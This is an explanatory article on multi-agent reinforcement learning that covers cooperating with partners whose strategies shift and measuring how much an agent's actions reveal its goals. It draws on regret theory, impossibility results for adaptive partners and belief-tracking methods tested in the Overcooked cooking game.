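# Learning to cooperate with partners whose strategies shift, and how agents reveal or hide their intentions

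## What does it mean for a partner's strategy to shift, and for behaviour to give away a goal?

Multi-agent learning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with programs learning while other programs or people act alongside them. In cooperative settings everyone gains by working together, but an agent (the learner being trained) can't observe its partner's strategy or goal directly and has to infer them from the partner's behaviour. This is hard because the partner may change its strategy just when the agent has got used to it, and because the partner's actions may reveal little about its goal. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, list understanding other agents as one of four capabilities that cooperation needs, along with communication, commitments and institutions. In one of their examples, a driver is trying to cut across several lanes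 of fast traffic, and a nearby self-driving car does better if it recognises the driver's intention.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

Suppose two cooks share a small kitchen. A program controls one of them, the agent. The other, its partner, may be another program or a person. The *state* is everything about the kitchen at one moment that affects what happens next, including where each cook stands, what lies on the counter, and which pots are full. An *action* is a single move, such as stepping left or picking up an onion. Each finished dish earns the pair one point of *reward*, and an *episode* is one work shift, after which the kitchen resets. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more reward, without being shown the right moves.

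Researchers use kitchens like this, mostly in versions of the cooking video game Overcooked. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) built one with three recipes. Every dish needs an ingredient from each cook's side of the room, and the cooks cannot talk, so each must guess which dish the other has in mind.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R and a transition function T(s′ | s, a). The transition function gives the probability that the kitchen ends up in state s′ after action a in state s. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that the model assumes transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and that guarantees for standard learning algorithms depend on this assumption.

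*Regret* is how much less reward an agent earns than a stated comparison policy would have. If the best policy would have delivered ten dishes and the agent delivered seven, its regret is three. The choice of comparison policy matters when the partner's strategy changes. Suppose the partner makes soup for ten orders and then salad for ten, and the agent earns one point for each order where it helps with the right dish. Helping with soup throughout earns 10 points, while switching to salad when the partner does earns 20. An agent that earns 12 points does better than the best fixed policy but has a regret of eight compared with the best switching policy.

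### Why the agent sees a different world

Suppose the partner likes to chop. When the agent leaves a whole onion on the counter, there is a 0.9 chance that the onion will be chopped when the agent comes back. Then the partner switches to plating, and the chance drops to 0.1. Nothing else in the kitchen has changed, but from the agent's side, the same action in the same state now usually has a different result.

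Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, write this out exactly. Let m be the state just after the agent's move, b the partner's action, and ψ(b | m; κ) the partner's policy, where κ stands for the numbers that describe its manner of playing. If the agent's own move has a certain outcome, their formula reduces to

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ ψ(b | m; κ) · T(s′ | m, b), summed over the partner's possible actions b.

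T describes the physics of the kitchen and does not depend on κ. But all of the agent's data come from P, which combines the physics with the partner's habits, so when κ changes, P changes too and the agent has new dynamics to learn.

Old experience can then mislead the agent. If the agent left out 90 onions beside the chopping partner and 81 were chopped, it would estimate the chance of an onion being chopped at 0.9. After the partner turns to plating, that chance drops to 0.1, but an agent that averages over its whole history needs another 90 onions before its estimate falls to 0.5. Many deep-learning agents make this problem worse because they are built to train repeatedly on a replay memory, a store of past experience. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this store no longer reflects the dynamics the agent now faces.

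Researchers call a partner whose strategy shifts *non-stationary*. Such shifts affect the agent's score as well as its predictions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected reward can change even when its own policy and the objective environment stay the same. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from the single-agent version of the problem, where the environment itself changes. The two are much harder to tell apart in practice. In a shared kitchen, an unchopped onion might mean that the partner has new habits or that the knife is missing.

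### Four ways a partner can change

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues group partners into those that don't adapt, those that adapt slowly and those that adapt abruptly. This grouping doesn't cover what causes the change or whether it is still the same partner, so it helps to distinguish four cases.

In a *sudden switch*, the partner changes its strategy (its overall way of playing) all at once. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Against an opponent who betrays at random three times in four, the best reply is to betray every time. If that opponent switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, the learned reply is no longer optimal, because the opponent now answers each betrayal with another.

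The same survey defines *slow drift* as change in which the distance between the partner's policies in consecutive rounds stays below some small number ε. The total change can still be large. A partner whose chance of chopping falls by one percentage point per shift goes from 0.9 to 0.1 in eighty shifts, and no single shift looks odd. An agent can keep up by steadily favouring recent data, but a rate of forgetting that suits drift may be far too slow for a switch. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) describes both risks. Trusting stale experience for too long makes learning inefficient or misleading, while reacting too aggressively discards useful knowledge and disrupts coordination that was working.

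A partner may also change its strategy in response to the agent's own behaviour, and such a partner is called adaptive. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, imagine an autonomous car that learns to brake in order to slow the human driver behind it. The human slows down the first time they meet. But because the car braked for no visible reason, the human drives around it the next time, and the policy the car learned no longer works.

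When both sides adapt, each can keep changing its strategy in response to the other indefinitely. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, in which one player favours paper, the other learns scissors, the first learns rock, and so on. The same can happen to two cooks who are trying to make the same dish. If each makes today what the other made yesterday, they swap dishes and still don't match. Biswas and colleagues warn that an agent which treats a person as fixed may set off further shifts in that person's play, and that the pair may then oscillate without settling on any recipe. Loftin and Oliehoek proved in 2022 that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner.

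The last kind of shift is *replacement*, in which a new cook takes over. If the agent cannot see who it is working with, this looks just like a sudden switch. But a familiar partner may return to an old habit, whereas a new cook has no history with the agent. Work on cooperating with unfamiliar teammates is called ad hoc teamwork, and *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) describes an open form of it in which the number and types of teammates change during play.

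*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) gives some evidence that no single policy suits every partner. In a hunting game and a foraging game, no policy reached the best possible performance with every type of teammate, even when training had included all the types. The teammates were scripts that the researchers had picked to be diverse, so the result shows that such cases exist but gives little indication of how common they are. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) measures the effect of an unannounced change of partners. Its agent, PACE, played ten episodes of a version of Overcooked in which the partners changed after the fifth, and it cleared its memory when its rewards suggested that something had changed. Its success rate was 0.435, compared with 0.553 when the partners stayed the same. Two comparison agents whose policies did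 not respond to their partners had success rates of about 0.12.

### Treating the strategy as a hidden parameter

A common way to formalise this is to represent the partner's strategy as a variable, z, that the agent cannot see. A *hidden-parameter decision process* is a Markov decision process whose transitions, T(s′ | s, a, z), and rewards, R(s, z), depend on z as well as on the visible state. With z fixed, the problem is an ordinary decision process, and ordinary methods apply. The agent must also infer z from what happens and choose its policy accordingly. In the kitchen example, z might be a single number for how much of the chopping the partner will do.

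*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) developed the idea for objects, such as a bat of unknown weight or a cup with an unknown amount of liquid, before it was applied to partners. This version is easier for the learner because the parameter stays fixed for the whole task, the agent knows when it has picked up a new bat, and the rewards are the same for every bat.

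Partners break all three conditions. Xie and colleagues let z affect rewards as well as transitions. They hold it constant within an interaction but let it change between interactions, by a rule they call the *latent dynamics*:

zᵢ₊₁ ~ f(· | zᵢ, τᵢ)

The partner's next strategy is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on its current strategy and on τᵢ, the record of the interaction that just ended. Because τᵢ includes the agent's own actions, the formula covers the adaptive partner. The other cases are special forms of f. A switch is a rare, large jump, drift is a series of short steps, and a replacement is a fresh draw that ignores the past. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) relaxes the model further by letting z change within an episode, on the grounds that people's approaches can shift rapidly in the middle of a task.

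The method assumes that a short list of numbers can represent the partner's strategy, and that these numbers change in a predictable way. Xie and colleagues think this is reasonable for people in many situations, but acknowledge that it can fail, for example when the partner is also a reinforcement learner.

### The goal as a second hidden quantity

A partner's strategy is how it plays, and its goal is what it is trying to achieve in the current episode. Either can change without the other. Suppose two cooks receive an order for soup or salad at the start of each shift, but only one sees the ticket. The other has to infer the order by watching the first. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) study this arrangement in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, with two players: Alice, who knows the goal, and Bob, who does not. The agent can play either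 role, so it may be inferring its partner's goal, or its partner may be inferring the agent's.

How much does an action give away? The basic tool is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average weight of evidence that one observation gives for p over q when p is the true distribution. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping them can change its value. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

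*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Strouse and colleagues compute it between goals and actions as the average KL divergence between the cook's policy under each goal and the cook's average policy over all goals. The average policy is what an onlooker who doesn't know the goal would predict.

Put numbers on it. Soup and salad are equally likely. The onions are on the left and the lettuce is on the right. With a soup order the cook goes left with probability 0.9, and with a salad order it goes left with probability 0.1. Averaged over the two goals, it goes left half the time. Under the soup goal the divergence from that average is

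0.9 · log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

and by symmetry the salad goal gives the same, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits per action. The onlooker began with one bit of uncertainty and loses just over half of it by watching one move. A guess that was right half the time is now right nine times in ten.

Two such moves in a row from the same position give about 0.74 bits in total, less than twice what one move gives, because the second partly repeats the first. No number of moves can give more than the one bit there was to learn. Behaviour can also be predictable without being informative. A cook who goes left with probability 0.9 whatever the order is just as predictable once the order is known, but the cook's moves reveal nothing about the order.

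Strouse and colleagues observe that when actions contain no information about the goal, an onlooker who sees only those actions cannot guess the goal better than chance. A high value does not guarantee that an onlooker will guess well, because it measures all the information available in the actions, and a real onlooker with limited computing power may miss some of it.

### Where the two problems meet

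*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) reports that methods which keep beliefs about a teammate's type usually assume the type never changes. If the teammate switches to a type the learner had nearly ruled out, the learner can be very slow to correct its beliefs. If the learner had given the new type a probability of exactly zero, it may never correct them.

How quickly the agent notices a change of goal depends on how clearly the partner's moves reveal that goal. Suppose that after many soup shifts the agent is 99.9% sure of soup, and the partner switches to salad. The agent needs about 10 bits of evidence to get back to even odds. If the partner goes to the correct side with probability 0.9, each move supplies on average 2.5 bits in favour of salad over soup (the KL divergence between the two policies), so the agent needs about four moves. If the partner goes to the correct side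 only 60% of the time, each move supplies about 0.12 bits on average, and the agent needs roughly 85 moves. The goal changes just as abruptly in both cases, but in the second the agent may never detect the change if the shift is short.

A partner that signals its goal is easier to follow when it changes. Strouse and colleagues train agents to do this with information regularization, which adds a reward or penalty for the information that actions carry about the goal. Biswas and colleagues trained agents that learned both to take the initiative and to wait. Waiting makes sense if the partner's next few moves are likely to show which recipe it has chosen.

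A signal can also lose its meaning when the environment changes. Moving left shows that an agent plans to make soup only while the onions are on the left. In a game used by Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, a speaker sees the colour of the target and sends a message to a listener, who has to move there. The two develop a private code through shared reward. Halfway through training, the researchers recoloured the landmarks, so the pair had to work out a new mapping.

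## Can any learner be certain of cooperating with a partner who adapts?

A learner can't be certain of cooperating with a partner who adapts unless something restricts how the partner may adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved this for infinitely repeated matrix games. In each round of such a game, the learner and its partner pick actions at the same moment, and a table gives the payoff for every pair of actions. Each sees the other's past moves. The learner's score is its long-run average payoff per round, so a bad start alone doesn't lower it. The learner knows the payoff table and lacks only the partner's strategy, which can make each move depend on everything that has happened so far.

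### Two kinds of regret

Loftin and Oliehoek measure regret against a short list of strategies called *experts*, the simplest of which plays one action for ever. *External regret* takes the partner's actual moves b₁, b₂, … as given and measures how much more the best expert e would have earned against those same moves than the agent earned with its own actions a₁, a₂, …:

external regret after s rounds = maxₑ (1/s) · Σ [G(e, bₙ) − G(aₙ, bₙ)]

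G is the payoff table. *Adaptive regret* replays the whole game with the expert in the agent's place and lets the partner react:

adaptive regret = maxₑ V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

V is the long-run average payoff, π the agent's strategy and φ the partner's.

Minimising the two measures can require opposite behaviour. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 points if both cooperate and 0.2 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 1 and the victim 0. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 60 points each in 100 rounds. Against the partner's recorded moves, constant betrayal would have earned 100 points, so the external regret is 40. But a real tit-for-tat partner would have betrayed in every round after the first, leaving the constant betrayer with 20.8 points. An agent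 that drives its external regret to zero in this game must learn to betray. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* uses tracking regret to infer a partner's type. This measure lets the comparison switch experts a set number of times but still takes the partner's moves as given.

### A partner who never forgives

Adaptive regret is the right measure for a partner who reacts, but it is much harder to keep low. Loftin and Oliehoek show this with a small game. In kitchen terms, the payoffs are:

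| | Partner makes soup | Partner makes salad | Partner bakes bread alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent makes soup** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent makes salad** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent faces one of two partners and doesn't know which. The soup partner makes soup until the agent first makes salad, and then bakes bread for ever. The salad partner does the same with soup and salad swapped. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*, because a single wrong move brings permanent punishment.

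An agent that knew which partner it had would earn 2 per round. The partner's first dish shows which partner it is, but the agent must choose its own first dish before seeing it, and a wrong choice permanently lowers what the agent can earn. If the agent starts with soup with probability p, its average is at most 1 + p with the soup partner and at most 2 − p with the salad partner. The best average it can guarantee is 1.5, by tossing a coin and sticking with the result. Its adaptive regret is then 0.5 with either partner, and later learning cannot reduce it.

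Loftin and Oliehoek think a partner might reasonably retreat to a safe option after a bad start, even though such grim triggers seem out of place in a cooperative setting. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) gives a familiar example, in which a person permanently stops using an AI system because it didn't behave as expected.

### Partners who give second chances

One way around the problem is to assume that the partner is *flexible*, meaning that each expert e has a long-run value μₑ that a trial of reasonable length will reveal, whatever has happened before. Formally, after any history, the average payoff from following e for s rounds differs from μₑ by an expected amount of at most c · s⁻ʳ, for some constants c and r > 1/4. With c = 1 and r = 1/2, for example, the estimate from a trial of 100 rounds is off by at most 0.1 on average. De Farias and Megiddo's strategic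 experts algorithm (2003) tries experts over longer and longer stretches and has no adaptive regret in the long run against any flexible partner.

Many ordinary learners aren't flexible, however. One example is *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, in which a player counts how often the other side has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Suppose the agent makes soup 1,000 times with such a partner and then switches to salad. The partner's counts favour soup until the agent has made more than 1,000 salads, so the agent earns nothing for about 1,000 rounds and then 2 per round forever. After a 500-round trial, the agent would have valued salad at 0. A longer trial would have worked here, but the wait grows with the length of the history, so no fixed trial length is always enough.

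Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition. A partner is *open-ended* if committing to expert e for ever yields the same long-run average μₑ after every possible history:

V(e, φ | h) = μₑ for all histories h

An open-ended partner always forgives eventually, but there is no limit on how long it may take. A partner that plays a grim trigger strategy is not open-ended, because it never forgives. A partner that uses fictitious play is open-ended in every fully cooperative game when the experts are fixed actions.

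Fictitious play isn't a difficult partner in the soup game, because the agent knows the payoffs and can keep making soup until its partner adapts. It matters because any assumption loose enough to allow such a natural learner may also allow much worse partners, as the open-ended condition does.

### The theorem

For any N ≥ 3, there is a game with N actions per player, and a finite set of experts, such that for every learning algorithm some open-ended partner causes an adaptive regret of at least

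½ · [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and δ is a positive number that can be arbitrarily small. As δ shrinks to zero, the bound approaches 1/18 (about 0.056) for N = 3 and 0.32 for N = 10. For very large N, it approaches one half.

The theorem shows that for each learning algorithm there is a partner built to defeat it, not that one partner defeats every learner. Loftin and Oliehoek define a measure, open-ended regret, that doesn't count early mistakes against the agent, but the same bound holds for it.

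### Why both committing and exploring can fail

The proof uses a coordination game in which the pair earn 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. It starts with a partner who chooses actions at random. With ten actions, the agent earns an average of 0.1 per round whatever it does, and it learns nothing about which action would be best with a partner who could be led to cooperate.

The first case is a learner that always commits to one action eventually. Against the random partner, it has almost certainly committed by some round τ. At least one of the ten actions, say action 7, has at most a one in ten chance of being its final choice. A second partner plays at random up to round τ, and afterwards plays 7 whenever the learner has just played 7 and at random otherwise. The two partners look identical until τ, so the learner usually commits to an action other than 7 and never sees a reason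 to reconsider. It averages at most about 0.2, while an agent that always played 7 would average 1.

A learner that never stops exploring would eventually find action 7, but it still fails with a different partner, one that knows its learning algorithm. Each time the learner switches to a new action, this partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with it, plays at random for that long, and only then begins to match. The learner would eventually be rewarded for any action it stuck with, but it nearly always switches too early. The partner halves its allowed chance of error with every switch, so the total chance that the learner ever outlasts the random play stays below δ. The learner's average reward is about 0.1, when it could have been 1.

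An algorithm might settle in some runs and not in others, for instance by tossing a coin at the start. Let γ be the probability that it never settles when it plays the random partner. Its regret is at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ in the first trap and at least γ · [(N − 1)/N − δ] in the second. Raising γ lowers the first bound and raises the second, so the learner does best where the two are equal. With ten actions, and after a small simplification of the second bound, they are equal at γ ≈ 0.44, where the regret is about 0.36. This is rounded down to 0.32 in the theorem.

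### How much the result rules out

These partners are clearly contrived. The second must know the agent's algorithm and uses that knowledge to avoid coordinating. If it shares the agent's payoff, it gives up its own reward too. The proof allows this because it doesn't depend on the partner's payoffs.

If a learner always explores, a program could act as such a partner by simulating the learner. If the learner may or may not commit, the simulation might never finish, so the full theorem needs partners that no computer could run. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable, open-ended partner. They note that most published algorithms either always commit or always explore, which narrows this gap.

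Real partnerships end, and a limit as time goes to infinity doesn't by itself give the loss after 50 rounds. But an infinite game is easier for a learner in one respect, because losses during any finite period of exploration don't affect the limit. Results for finite games are no better for the learner. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that for any learner there is a game, and an opponent with unlimited memory, that make its regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. This measure of regret includes how the opponent would have responded if the learner had played differently.

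Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) suggest assuming that the partner adapts for a reason. One version requires the partner's strategy to be the simplest best reply to its beliefs about the agent. A partner that is certain the agent will make soup would then not play a grim trigger, because "always make soup" earns the same reward and is simpler. A partner that thinks soup and salad equally likely has a reason to adapt. Another version limits how many layers of reasoning the partner uses. At level 0 it plays a fixed strategy, at level 1 it adapts to partners with fixed strategies, and at higher levels it reasons about partners that adapt. They offer no algorithm with a guarantee under either assumption.

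### Guarantees from limited memory

Limited memory prevents a partner from punishing an agent forever, but Nguyen-Tang and Arora find that it doesn't by itself make learning feasible. They study games with changing states, in which the opponent responds to the agent's recent policies. Even if the opponent's response rule never changes, the agent's regret can grow with every episode until there have been roughly as many episodes as there are possible policies. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁵. Learning becomes feasible when the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, because trying one policy then gives information about many others. Total regret then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes cut the average regret tenfold.

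Liu and colleagues describe a partner that needs to remember only one round, even though the agent's first move decides the rest of the game. The partner opens with one of two marker moves. In round two, it copies the agent's first move if it played one marker and does the opposite if it played the other. After that, it keeps repeating its own last move. The partner chooses its marker to suit the agent's habits, so at least half the time it ends up betraying in every later round, although a different first move by the agent would have made it cooperate forever.

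Liu and colleagues exclude such partners by requiring the influence of old events to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the ratio between the partner's probabilities of taking any given action after each history must lie between 1 − γ^(L+1) and its inverse, where γ is now a constant below 1 that sets the speed of forgetting. With γ = 0.5 and nine matching rounds, anything older can change a probability by only about 0.1%. They prove that some forgetting of this kind is necessary, and that the comparison strategy must also forget and must change slowly.

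How demanding this is depends on the algorithm. The simplest one uses a simplified form of regret and requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. If L is zero, a partner that cooperates half the time after one history must then cooperate between about 44% and 56% of the time after every other. Tit-for-tat is far outside that range. A second algorithm covers partners who have a fixed memory length, occasionally move at random, and change their rule slowly. A tit-for-tat player who moves at random one round in ten would qualify. The random moves help because they eventually erase the effect of any mistake. But the required number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable average regret, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many rounds.

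A guarantee is much easier to get if the agent has a list of possible partners. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) covers a known, finite set of opponents who remember the last m rounds. If they don't randomise, the agent can play m moves to which at least two candidates would respond differently, and rule out at least one of them. With twenty candidates and a five-round memory, this takes about 100 rounds at most, after which the agent can compute its best play. If opponents randomise, the agent needs repeated tests to tell them apart, and the guarantee drops to about half of the best achievable payoff.

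### Guarantees from sensible learning

One could instead assume that the partner is a rational learner with beliefs about the agent. Loftin and Oliehoek doubted this approach because the beliefs become circular: the agent's beliefs must allow for the partner's actual strategy, which depends on the partner's beliefs about the agent, and so on. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by constructing a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs over the class itself. Players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain much by changing strategy alone.

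That still doesn't guarantee cooperation. If two players earn 2 each when both choose A, 1 each when both choose B and nothing otherwise, then both choosing B is also a Nash equilibrium. The construction is also far from practical. A program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it can't compute how close the approximation is.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice. In general, these agents converge to strategies that are nearly optimal given their own beliefs, but this does not guarantee cooperation with a stranger.

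A more modest assumption is that partners learn competently and get on with each other. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) calls a group socially intelligent if every member keeps its external regret low against anyone, and any two members do about as well together as they would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. People who work well together might fit this description. A newcomer can still fail with such a group, because its members might open every game with a secret code and fall back on cautious, low-regret play with anyone who gets it wrong.

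Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, let the newcomer study recordings of the group first. Codes still take a lot of data to learn. With two actions and a five-move code, there are 1,024 possible joint openings, and by their formula the recordings must cover about 920 of them to keep the chance of failure below 10%. In their solution, the newcomer imitates the group only for the opening rounds, then commits to a fixed mix of actions, chosen so that the partner's best reply earns the partner at least as much as before. Because the partner learns competently, it will find a reply about that good. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the opening, but not with the length of the whole game. The method assumes the recordings include each player's private payoffs, which would rarely be true of recordings of people.

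Hidden payoffs are a serious obstacle even when the partner is known to learn well. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study an agent that tries to lead a partner to the agent's Stackelberg outcome, the best result the agent can get by committing to one mix of actions and letting the partner reply. Even if the agent knows that the partner's external regret per round goes to zero and that the partner's payoffs are one of two possible tables, it has no method that works against every such partner. For any method it uses, some partner of this kind can hide which table is correct and make the agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

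An agent that knows its partner's learning rule can sometimes work out the partner's hidden payoffs and then steer the partner. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is possible when the partner uses a certain gradient-based method with known step sizes. Partners that use fictitious play are much harder to steer here than in the soup game. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) proves that, when such a partner's payoffs are hidden, finding even a locally best commitment to within ε can take at least e^(C/ε) rounds on average, for some constant C. Halving ε squares that number. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a similar divide found by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli. In some games, an agent needs exponentially many rounds to learn the best commitment against partners who favour whichever action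 has had the highest average payoff so far. It needs far fewer against partners who would also notice if they could have gained by replacing one action with another every time they used it. A method that learns a partner's latent dynamics from experience, such as Xie and colleagues', therefore depends on how much the partner's behaviour reveals under its learning rule.

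## How can a learner notice that its partner has switched strategy?

An agent can keep a list of strategies its partner might be using and check after every move which one best predicted what the partner did. Researchers call each strategy a *type*, and each type is a complete policy. A list for the kitchen might contain a cook who chops, a cook who plates and a cook who mostly waits.

The agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each type, that add up to 1. When the partner acts, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability that a partner of that type would take that action, then rescaling them all. If the chopper reaches for the knife 60% of the time and the plater 20%, one reach for the knife turns even odds into three to one in favour of the chopper.

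After a partner switches strategy, old evidence slows the learner in updating its belief about which strategy the partner is using. *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, Alkoby and Stone, 2019) addresses this problem. A learner can avoid it by continually giving less weight to older evidence, or by looking for the moment of the switch and restarting its belief from there. Some newer methods keep no explicit belief during play and instead use a neural network trained to respond to the partner's recent behavior.

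Much of this research belongs to ad hoc teamwork, in which one agent has to join teammates it has never met. A closely related problem is *zero-shot coordination*, which Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* as getting independently developed agents to cooperate with partners they have never seen. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, the two problems differ in that a zero-shot learner may not change its behaviour during the interaction. Recent papers often use the name for agents that do adapt during a game.

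### Overcooked, the usual test

Most of these methods are tested on the cooking game Overcooked. In the standard research version, two cooks on a small grid carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and take it to a serving counter. Both cooks receive the same reward for each delivery. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the game's five original layouts.

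The layout determines how much the cooks depend on each other. In an open room, one cook could make soup alone, but more slowly. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter divides the room so that one cook can reach only the onions and plates, and the other only the pots and the serving counter. Neither can finish a soup without the other.

Both cooks can see the whole kitchen. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives this as a reason for using the game, since any difficulty in coordinating must then come from the partner's behaviour, not missing information. Other versions hide part of the room or add recipes. Longer games also matter for studying switches, because the 400 or 600 steps used in many earlier studies leave little time to learn one strategy, let alone two.

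### Building the list of types from recorded games

Early methods relied on researchers to write the list of partner types by hand. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, from November 2025, describes TALENTS, a method that builds the list from recorded play. The paper uses a cooking game with two recipes, three cooking stations, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. Each game lasts 2,400 steps, or four minutes.

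The researchers began with a population of programs that play in different ways. In one version, they trained 24 programs to have different preferences by adding rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as chopping, plating or washing up. They then recorded 500 to 700 games, none of which involved people.

Next, they trained a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data and then reconstruct or predict from the compressed version. The encoder turns 50 steps of a player's behaviour into a latent strategy z, a list of eight numbers. The decoder receives z and the player's current view of the kitchen, and predicts the player's next 50 actions. Training maximises

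E[log p(next actions | z, current view)] − β · KL(q(z | recent play) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second keeps the encoder's output q close to a fixed, simple distribution p(z), so that a point picked from the latent space is likely to decode into sensible play. The next move often depends only on where the player is standing, so predicting 50 steps ahead pushes z towards describing the player's general behaviour.

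A clustering algorithm then groups the latent strategies, and each cluster becomes a type. The researchers chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. On the Open layout, the best number was 11.

The agent must now learn a good response to each type of partner. In every training game, the program picks a cluster, draws a latent strategy from it, and has the decoder play that strategy as the partner. The agent is told which cluster the partner came from. A learned table raises or lowers the agent's preference for each action according to that cluster, so the agent might become more likely to plate food when its partner is a chopper.

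The agent no longer knows which cluster applies when it meets a new partner. TALENTS uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action and compares the predictions with what the partner does. It doesn't identify the cluster by feeding the partner's recent play into the encoder, because people play differently from the recorded programs and an encoder can be unreliable on unfamiliar data.

### Letting old evidence fade

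A type's *loss* on a move is −ln p, where p is the probability the type gave to the partner's actual action. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. A standard method called *exponential weights* multiplies each type's weight by e^(−η·loss), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learning rate η controls how much each move changes the weights. With η = 1, the method is Bayes' rule.

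Exponential weights does almost as well as the best single type over the whole game, but no single type fits a partner who switches halfway through. Tracking regret sets a harder standard, because the comparison may switch too:

tracking regret = agent's total loss − total loss of the best sequence of types with at most m − 1 switches

The *fixed-share* algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, keeps this regret low by adding one step. After the usual update, every type puts a fraction α of its weight into a pot, and the algorithm divides the pot equally among the K types:

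new weight = (1 − α) · updated weight + α / K

No weight can fall below α/K, so every type stays within reach.

Suppose a learner uses exponential weights with η = 1 to judge whether its partner is a chopper or a plater. At every step, the type the partner is playing has a loss 1 lower than the other type's, so it gives the partner's action e (about 2.7) times the probability that the other type does. After 100 steps with a chopper, the odds are e¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) to 1 in favor of the chopper. If the partner then starts plating, each step divides those odds by e, so the learner needs another 100 steps just to return to even odds.

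Under fixed share, the plater's weight never falls that far. It settles at 3.9% while the partner is chopping. After the switch it rises to 12%, 28% and then 51%, so the belief reverses in three steps.

This speed makes the agent easier to mislead. A chopper who happens to make three plater-like moves in a row would also reverse the agent's belief. One more ordinary chopping move would correct the mistake, bringing the plater's weight back down to 29%. But if the agent crosses the kitchen each time its belief reverses, it may lose time it can't recover.

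The sharing rate α can be read as the probability that the partner redraws its type at random at each step. With a learning rate of η = 1, fixed share is the correct Bayesian update for such a partner. TALENTS uses α = 0.4, which taken literally means that the partner redraws its type on two steps in every five, more often than any cook would. It also uses a low learning rate of 0.2, so each move has little effect on its beliefs about the partner.

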